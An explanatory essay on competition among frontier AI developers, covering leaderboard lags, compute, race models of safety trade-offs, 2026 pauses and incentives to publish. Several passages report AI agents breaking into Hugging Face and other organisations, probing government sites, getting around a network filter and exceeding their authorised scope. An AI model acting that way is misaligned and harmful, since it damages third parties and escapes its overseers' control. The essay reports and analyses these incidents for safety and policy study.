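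The count of three record-setters is slightly uncertain. Elon Musk's company xAI tied for first place in July 2025, when Grok 4 got the same score as OpenAI's o3. In the table that Epoch AI published a few weeks earlier, Grok 4 was 0.16 points ahead, which would make xAI a fourth record-setter. The margin of error on each score is several points, so neither the tie nor the lead means much.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that a new model took the lead 17 times after February 2024, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks. That count includes cases where a company beat its own model, so it can make the contest between companies look more open than it is. Only two of the six changes in the table above moved first place from one company to another.

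In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models and publishes its own index, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third. By late November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second on the index. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, put Astra three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on that index and level with it on the ECI. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was one point behind Astra.

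### How far behind the others are

To express a follower's distance in months, one can look up when a leading model first reached the follower's score. Applying that to the June table gives the following:

| Developer | Model and release | Score | Months since a leader reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 154.6 | 4 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.4 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 153.2 | 6 |
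| Zhipu AI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 152.7 | 7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta, April 2026 | 148.9 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 149.7 | 9 |

These figures are rough. The record rose by about 1.3 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so a three-point error in a score changes the estimated lag by more than two months. But all six developers were well under a year behind, and four of them were Chinese.

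In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. The lag appears to be longer for hacking and other cyber skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for these skills, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

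The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and put it four to seven months behind. It had put earlier open-weight models six to ten months behind, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap widened again. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

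Those two findings are compatible, because a lag in months measures only the age of the result that was matched. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the pseudonymous yaroslavvb (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as GPT-5.4 had 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score. In November, more than five months after Fable 5 came out, Mowshowitz wrote that there was still no open-weight model in Fable's class.

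Public tests may also make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are, since developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, Epoch AI's estimate of four months would be closer to eight. This correction could be too large, because people who keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version.

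Judging by the numbers, about three developers alternate in the lead, and at least six more follow within a year. DeepMind took seven months to produce a rival to GPT-3, so the followers' delay has not changed much since 2020. Far more companies now follow that closely, even though the models cost much more to train.

### Chips and spending

Companies are adding computing capacity so quickly that a developer has to buy a lot just to keep its place. New capacity doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to an October 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's page of researcher Josh You's work.

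Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google alone held about a quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the total in 2025. A frontier developer without its own chips therefore has to rent from a handful of companies, some of which, like Google, are also its competitors.

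According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before. Most of that money won't go into training frontier models, but it indicates how much spending a newcomer would compete with for chips and electricity. Ho expects leading developers to have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each.

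xAI's Colossus 2 was the largest single AI data center in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. In a post reprinted in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully bigger until the second half of 2027.

xAI is also a good example of why chips don't settle the matter. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, it trained Grok 4 with over seven times as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. Google had a similar problem with its coding tools. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* cites an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini, although Google had almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined. A developer probably can't stay at the front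 with a tenth of its rivals' computing power, but it can certainly fall behind with more than they have.

Chinese developers' supply of chips depends on governments as well as money. American export controls limit which chips they can buy, and China's own chips are not as good. Ho thinks the gap in computing power hasn't changed much so far and is unlikely to narrow in the next two or three years, though smuggled and rented chips help. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

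### When models help with the research

The leaders would pull away fastest if their models could do a large part of their research. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader's newest model makes its researchers 30% faster and a rival's older model makes the rival's researchers 15% faster. After a year, the leader has gained about two months' worth of work on the rival. If the models made the leader's researchers three times as fast and the rival's twice as fast, the leader would gain a year's worth.

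Developers report that AI is doing a rapidly growing share of their work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

Producing more code doesn't speed up research by the same proportion. If researchers spend half their time on code and half on work that AI can't speed up, and every project needs both in fixed amounts, then even instant coding lets them finish at most twice as many projects. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has analysed Anthropic's figures with this problem in mind, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. Epoch AI answered "Not yet" in its October 2026 essay *Can AI automate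 AI R&D yet?*

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

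METR was able to look more closely in the autumn and published an assessment on 5 November. According to Globaia's summary, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was subjective, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

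METR's figure for the recent trend in capabilities was higher than the one Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Rankings such as the ECI compare mostly released models, so a company could be further ahead than its public scores suggest. A follower might also have a strong unannounced model, as DeepMind did for most of 2021.

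## What competition does to caution

A developer with a lead of only a few weeks may lose it by stopping to work out why its last model misbehaved. Many people conclude that competition makes AI developers careless. Researchers have modeled this idea mathematically since at least 2013, and two of them published an experiment on it in 2026. The conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic that year is a harder test, and it only partly fits the models.

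### A race with a single choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between n teams to build the first AI. The paper appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, and several later models build on it.

Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum μ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winning team's s affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

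A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's working AI at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. If it goes just below, it wins the race and can expect about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team values that success at 1 − e. It therefore stops undercutting when

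s − Δ = s(1 − e), or s = Δ/e.

The leader's safety is Δ/e, or 1 if its lead Δ is larger than the enmity e. If the leader were any safer, the second team would overtake it, and it gains nothing by being less safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without writing out this comparison.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 0.8. If the enmity falls to 0.2, safety rises to 0.5. The lead is a fraction of what a team would gain by dropping all its precautions, so if complete safety added a year of work, a lead of 0.1 would be about five weeks.

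Nobody in this race wants a disaster. In the first example, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.2 and the second team 0.1. If both could commit to complete safety, they could expect 1 and 0.5, five times as much. But the leader knows that the second team could then win by being slightly less careful.

Countries may be more hostile to each other than companies are. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that if the United States tries to reach AGI before China, both safety practices and the rules on them could get worse. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A country could therefore cut its precautions because it wrongly believes a rival is racing.

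### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when nobody knows in advance how capable each team will turn out to be. They compared three cases. In the first, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows everyone's. With an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

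| Maximum capability (μ) | Teams | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

When μ is higher, skill matters more in the race and skipping precautions matters less, and the risk is lower in every case.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When all teams know each other's capability, the top two of five tend to be closer in capability than two teams alone, so the leader has less room for caution. The exception, in the fourth column, occurs when teams know only their own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. At μ = 4, the risk therefore falls slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

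The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues more. Teams are always safest when they know no team's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell whether it is behind has less reason to gamble. Knowing everyone's capability is much more dangerous than knowing only one's own at μ = 4, but somewhat safer at μ = 1. Armstrong and colleagues found that it is safer when both μ and enmity are low.

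In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" judged that real teams were close to complete ignorance, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build or which route led there. That is less true now, because developers can use scaling laws to predict roughly what their next training run will achieve, and public rankings to see where their rivals stand, apart from any models those rivals keep to themselves. In the paper's model, hiding that information would often reduce the risk. But the paper adds that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach agreements.

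The formula Δ/e gives some support to the case for a single careful group, because a developer far enough ahead can choose complete safety without losing the race. But a group can't choose to be far ahead, and in 2026 nobody was. The model also assumes that every precaution slows development, that teams choose their level of safety only once, and that they agree on how dangerous the AI is. A team that thinks the danger is small will take fewer precautions than the formula predicts.

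### Longer races and shared profits

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers choose between safe and unsafe work in each round. A safe developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, s. Two competing developers share a small income each round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize. The probability of losing everything is p for a developer that is always unsafe and half that for one that is unsafe half the time. A developer that is caught being unsafe in any round also earns nothing for that round, and a safe rival gets the whole income. The model has a population of 100 virtual developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

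In a short race the prize matters far more than the income, and two thresholds decide what happens. If everyone is unsafe, the race ends s times as fast, but each developer keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe when

p > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the entire prize, so unsafe habits spread unless the risk is higher still:

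p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful without any rules. Below 33%, they earn more on average by being unsafe. In between, they would all gain from safety but end up unsafe anyway. Han and colleagues found that this middle range grows with the number of developers, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless developer that wins.

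Monitoring makes little difference in a short race but matters a lot in a long one, where developers can't afford to lose the income they earn each round. Han and colleagues found that developers in long races can be too careful, and recommended encouraging them to take risks in such cases. But they measured welfare by the developers' average earnings, and where they let an accident hurt others, they spread the loss among the racers. People outside the industry who would also suffer from an accident have little reason to accept that recommendation.

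A different way to slow a race is to make winning it less valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI developers sign a "windfall clause", a promise to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If the winner gives much of its profit to causes that its rivals also like, they mind losing less, and this has the same effect as lower enmity. If developers pledge a share τ of the prize, and they consider the donations d times as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity is

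e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose both teams pledge half the prize and d is 0.2. The effective enmity falls to 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.36. Bova and colleagues found that developers often gain from such a pledge, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. In a typical race between two developers, both do better by pledging the whole windfall if they consider the donations at most about 40% as bad as a disaster.

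The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs it, so a single refusal leaves the race unchanged. Bova and colleagues show that developers would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. Making the winner pay looks harder because, as they acknowledge, a company with such large profits may also have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### An experiment with human players

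*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behave in a race of this sort. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played one of two companies developing a technology. In every round, both companies chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units. But a winner that had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. That chance was proportionally lower for a winner that had chosen unsafe development only part of the time.

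In the 90% group, two players who chose unsafe development for nine rounds could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 if both had always chosen safe development. People in that group still often chose unsafe development.

The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and both failed. People were unsafe just as often at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later, and the paper contradicts itself about the result. According to one chart's caption, these players were unsafe less often than the others, but the regression estimates and the discussion indicate that they were unsafe more often.

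The finding in the title came from a later, exploratory analysis. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, but the regressions support this only for rounds right after both players had chosen safely. In those rounds, each further step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant if the analysis accounts for the player's first choice in the race (p = 0.048), and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, each further step behind lowered the estimated odds of another.

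There is better evidence that players copied each other. Among players who had just made a safe choice, the odds of making an unsafe one in the next round were nearly twice as high if the rival had been unsafe as if the rival had been safe (p = 0.001). This is much closer to the usual picture of a race to the bottom, in which one company cuts corners because another did.

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a frontier developer's mistake could hurt people who had no part in the race.

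### Three laboratories dividing their computers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a paper from November, models three laboratories with a fixed amount of computing power at any time. Each divides it between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. The period in question starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that the laboratories spend 5% of their computing on safety and then raises this to 25%. The probability of a catastrophe over the whole period is:

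| Computing spent on safety | Laboratories race | Laboratories follow a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The extra safety work helps less than it could because racing laboratories respond by going faster. They raise the share of computing they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows once a quarter goes to safety.

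They race because each of them weighs only its own part of the danger against the whole of its private gain. A laboratory will wait another month only if the delay reduces the hazard, added up over the whole period, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, 0.25%. The prize for commercial leadership is a share π of the industry's value, here half, and κ = 0.075 measures how much a month's head start improves the chance of winning it. For three laboratories, the threshold is about 8.3%. If they all follow a common rule, one of them wins the prize however fast they all move, so the threshold is only 0.25%.

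The 75.0% figure is an input that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not a finding of his model. He then chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing on capability research, as he had assumed they do. He also assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, which determines how quickly safety research reduces risk in the model. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, neither racing nor coordinated laboratories would have a reason to slow down.

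The common rule also keeps risk low only if the laboratories are extraordinarily patient. To bring the risk down to 5.8%, they devote 0.06% of their computing to capability research and take 69 months to get through a period that racers finish in 18. If they may delay by at most 12 months, the risk is 47%. If racing carries a risk of 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Coordination still helps in that case, but there is much less risk to remove.

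Gan agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that more competitors mean more risk, which he puts at 53% with two racing laboratories and 81% with four or five. He also calculates that if one of three laboratories slows down alone to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. The careful laboratory therefore achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that the rule would bring if it bound all three, and it gives up much of its chance at the prize.

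### Competing for trust

All these models treat safety mainly as a cost, but customers also want it. A bank doesn't want an AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers, and a hospital doesn't want one that invents test results. A developer with a reputation for care can win such customers, and it has good reason to look for faults in its rivals' products and publicize them. Competition could make developers safer, as it has arguably done for carmakers.

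If extra sales made up half of what a developer in the first model loses through its precautions, its score would be c − s/2. The second team would have to cut its safety twice as far to overtake, and the leader's safety would double to 2Δ/e. In the example with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. If extra sales made up the whole loss, no developer would have a reason to skip precautions.

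Customers can reward only the safety they can see. They notice when a model gives dangerous answers or deletes their files, but they can't easily tell whether it would behave differently if nobody were checking, which is the failure alignment researchers worry about most. A developer that competes for trust may therefore spend its money on fixing visible faults and neglect hidden ones.

The long races in the model of Han and colleagues include some competition for trust, because a safe developer takes the income of a rival that is caught being unsafe. With their standard numbers, and leaving out the final prize, a developer facing a safe rival earns less per round from unsafe work than from safe work once the chance of getting caught passes 58%. In their example of a short race, the prize is worth 100 per round and the entire market only 4, so losing all its customers for a while matters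 little to a developer. Competition for trust should therefore restrain developers as long as they need today's customers, but less as they come to believe that AGI is close.

The experiment provides no evidence for or against this argument. In each round, its players earned exactly what players in Han and colleagues' model earn when nobody ever gets caught, and Fernández Domingos and Han list reputation among the things they left out. In Gan's model, too, income from customers doesn't affect how fast the laboratories go.

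### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the formula Δ/e, in which caution depends on the size of the lead. The change is striking because many people would have named Anthropic as the careful group that might build AGI safely on its own.

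Despite competition, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work within six months, without waiting for rivals to agree. The pauses followed accidents. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems, and on 20 July OpenAI found that a large group of its own AI agents had probably done it. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

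OpenAI's first pause covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that was meant to prepare its latest models for release. It lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model at the time. OpenAI lost some weeks of training to the pause but remained among the leading developers.

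Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and was first in Artificial Analysis's ranking that month. Any harm to its competitive position was too small to show in that ranking.

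OpenAI's second pause was broader. In September the company said it would halt "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Reports differ on the reason. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

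OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But by late November, GPT-6.2 Astra was out and close to the lead. Unless OpenAI had trained that model before the pause, the pause lasted about two months at most.

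If the companies were only racing to be first, none of these pauses should have happened, since both had close rivals that could use the time. Competition for trust explains the pauses better, because both companies had just had embarrassing failures. But fear of lawsuits or regulators would have the same effect, and so would self-interest, since a developer gets little use out of agents it can't keep inside a test. And the exposure in July came from a victim of the attack, not from a competitor looking for faults.

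The pauses were also small compared with the delays needed in the models. By Gan's figures, a two-week delay by all three laboratories in his model would reduce a 75% risk of catastrophe to about 74%. Both companies stopped some kinds of work after something went wrong, which is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a strong model before it has caused any trouble. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to that, since the company acted on its own tests and gave up a planned release.

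Anthropic's policy and its pause conflict less than they seem to. The company said in February that it would not fall behind a close rival for the sake of safeguards, and the delay it accepted in August was too short for a rival to overtake it. Neither event shows what it would do if caution delayed it by six months.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a joint slowdown. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described this as a rare case of competing laboratories agreeing on something so critical. One step Amodei proposed, letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, needed no agreement between developers. Anthropic committed to it alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI thus chose to copy a rival's precaution instead of undercutting it, although admitting evaluators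 is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than losing months of training.

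## Why a race changes what developers publish

The effect of a race on openness depends on what a developer has to disclose. If it publishes a method, it helps its rivals and may lose its lead in a close race. But it can let an outside evaluator learn a lot about its models without giving rivals anything to build with.

### Six kinds of information

| What a developer discloses | Who gains | Who may lose |
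|---|---|---|
| Methods that make models more capable | Rivals, who save the research, and customers, who get better products from everyone | The developer, which gives up part of its lead, and the public, if a closer race makes everyone less careful |
| Methods that make models safer | Rivals, and everyone a rival's model could harm | The developer, if the method also saves its rivals time or wins them customers |
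| Test results | Customers, regulators and researchers who have to judge a model | The developer, if the results are bad, and the public, if they show criminals what the model can do |
| Incidents | Other developers, who can look for the same fault, and the next potential victims | The developer, through lost customers, lawsuits and official inquiries |
| Its own level of progress | Governments and others who need time to prepare, and rivals who would hold back if they knew the developer was doing so | The developer, whose rivals learn how hard they must push to catch up |
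| Its plans | The same people, who learn what is coming | The developer, if rivals exploit the plans or critics hold it to them |

A developer can lose from every kind of disclosure, while others get most of the benefit. Incidents are the clearest example, because a developer that reports an accident suffers the embarrassment, and its rivals learn about a fault that their own models may share.

A race makes publishing riskier for developers, especially when they disclose capability methods. A developer that is only a month ahead might lose its lead by publishing a method that it could safely have shared with a two-year lead.

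Publishing a test result may also reveal to rivals that an approach works. If Wiener's argument about the atomic bomb also applies here, knowing that something can be built is half of what they need to know to build it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting evidence from METR's autumn assessment.

### Bostrom's case for and against openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers published more. He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible.

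He thought almost any extra openness was good in the short term. Any number of people can use the same code, so releasing it spreads existing techniques at very little cost. He expected the gain to be small because so much was already public.

In the long run, openness also affects how much developers invest. A company that can't profit from its ideas may look for fewer of them. Bostrom therefore couldn't tell whether a rule that made everyone more open would speed up AI development or slow it down. He thought a single developer that chose to publish more would probably speed it up, because its rivals could use the results and would still have reasons to invest.

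For the long term, he judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is essentially the alignment problem. The political problem is how to get the people who have an aligned AI to use it for the common good.

Faster progress leaves less time to solve either. Safety researchers already publish most of their work, so further openness would speed up capability research more than safety research. Bostrom considered this effect fairly weak. He added that people who care mainly about those alive today might welcome the speed, since almost 1% of the population dies each year and advanced AI might save many of them. People who give future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe.

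He was more worried that openness would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the front. Suppose the last piece of safety work takes six months and can start only when the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken by somebody less careful. A small lead also rules out safeguards that make an AI worse at its job, such as one that makes it run a hundred times slower.

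A race with more developers is also more likely to include one that goes ahead without safeguards. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of doing so (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

On the other side, Bostrom thought outsiders could do more for safety than for capability. Developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get less objective feedback about it. They soon learn whether a model can write a working program, but they may not learn how it behaves unobserved until it does harm. Outsiders without a stake in the product may also be more willing to work on safety, since everyone benefits from it. But he made an exception for an unusually altruistic and careful group, which might lose its focus by letting in less conscientious people.

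The political effects are less clear. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) described disagreement about openness among safety researchers, with many people afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI. Openness makes it harder for one developer to keep the benefits for itself, but Bostrom pointed out that it could also help a small group take everything. If computers are already powerful enough and only one idea is missing, whoever adds that idea to the published research might win, even if they are a few people in a garage. If computing power is the bottleneck, as it was for GPT-3, openness favours whoever has the most computing power.

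He welcomed openness about goals and governance but thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects. He called sharing safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it revealed little else. For code and science, he thought it might be best to publish while advanced AI is far away and stop as it gets close. He acknowledged that if a developer can stop publishing whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share AGI. By his reasoning, developers who expect AGI within a few years should already be publishing less.

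### Would a leader publish a safety method?

Publishing a safety method may be bad for the developer that found it, even if it is good for the world. In a hypothetical example, a leader has a 60% chance of winning the race and a method that cuts the risk of disaster from 10% to 5%. If the leader publishes the method, its rival becomes just as safe but also becomes five percentage points more likely to win, perhaps because it no longer has to do the research itself.

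| | Leader withholds | Leader publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader wins | 60%, with a 5% risk of disaster | 55%, with a 5% risk |
| Rival wins | 40%, with a 10% risk | 45%, with a 5% risk |
| Overall risk of disaster | 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 10% = 7% | 0.55 × 5% + 0.45 × 5% = 5% |
| Leader wins safely | 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% | 0.55 × 0.95 = 52.25% |
| Rival wins safely | 0.40 × 0.90 = 36% | 0.45 × 0.95 = 42.75% |

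Anyone who doesn't care who wins should want the leader to publish, because the risk falls from 7% to 5%. The leader itself gives up 4.75 points of its own safe win in exchange for 6.75 points of its rival's. Suppose it values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe win at v. It gains from publishing only if

6.75 × v > 4.75, or v > 0.70.

The developer therefore has to value a rival's safe win at more than about 70% of its own, which Armstrong and colleagues call an enmity below 0.3.

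The threshold is lower for a leader that fears disaster more. If it considers a disaster as bad as its own win is good, the two points of avoided risk count as a further gain, and v only has to exceed 0.41. The threshold also depends on how much publishing reduces the leader's chance of winning. If a disaster again counts as 0, v has to exceed 0.32 when the reduction is one point instead of five, and 0.83 when it is ten points.

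The example assumes that the rival will use the method if it learns about it. If the method slows development, a hurried rival may read the paper and decide not to use the method. The leader then loses little by publishing, but publishing doesn't make anyone safer.

### Findings that help with both

A dual-use finding helps with safety and also helps developers build more capable systems. The best-known example is training on human feedback. People mark which of two answers from a model they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

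Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. They wanted a way to teach a system aims that are hard to write down as a formula. The technique later helped developers train language models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

Training on human feedback also made the models much easier to sell. The original GPT-3 had learned only to continue a text, so it might follow a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year the company used the technique to make ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money into the race.

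Publishing such a method is closer to the example's ten-point case than to its one-point case. It is hard to say whether the world would have been safer if OpenAI and DeepMind had kept it to themselves. Their rivals might have sold worse-behaved models, but there might also have been fewer customers and less money for the next generation of models.

This example weakens Bostrom's conclusion about safety techniques, because his condition about spilling over excludes one of the most widely used techniques. Research that only finds faults comes closer to meeting that condition. A rival can learn what to fix from a test of whether models behave differently when they think nobody is watching, but the test doesn't provide the fix.

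### How developers could come to trust each other

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, looked for ways to change what a developer gains and loses by being careful. All three were working at OpenAI. They described careful development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would prefer that all developers be careful but each developer has reason to be less careful. They used "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies can cooperate and still compete in everything else.

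A developer in their analysis expects its rival to cooperate with probability p. It gets a if both cooperate, b if it alone cooperates, c if it alone cuts corners and d if neither cooperates. Cooperation is worthwhile if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With invented payoffs of a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 4, the developer does better by being careful only if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will be careful too. If b, the payoff for being the only careful one, rises from 0 to 2, the threshold falls to 50%. But if cutting corners has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, trust doesn't help until somebody changes the payoffs.

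A developer can give its rivals evidence that it is careful, and so raise their estimate of p, by showing how it makes decisions, letting outsiders visit or paying people to find faults. Joint safety research changes the payoffs, because a careful company loses less when others share the cost. Askell and colleagues recommended opening up gradually, so that neither side risks much at any step. They made exceptions for private data and for systems that are easy to misuse.

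The best precedent Askell and colleagues give is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects nuclear plants and helps them share good practice. People generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear body's programme and impose penalties. If so, mutual openness between companies may need outside enforcement.

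### Two recent models of disclosure

Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Bostrom about capability methods. In one version of his model, all three laboratories publish their capability findings at once and so work from the same frontier. Nobody can get ahead, so faster research doesn't improve anyone's chance of winning the prize.

Sharing also makes each laboratory give more weight to the danger. When the frontier is shared, a laboratory's research affects everyone's finishing date and the danger in the same proportion. Each laboratory therefore weighs the two as the whole industry would, instead of counting only its own part of the danger.

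If the only change were that the prize no longer depended on speed, the laboratories would put 0.33% of their computing into capability research instead of 50%. Full publication brings the figure down to 0.06%, the same as under a common rule.

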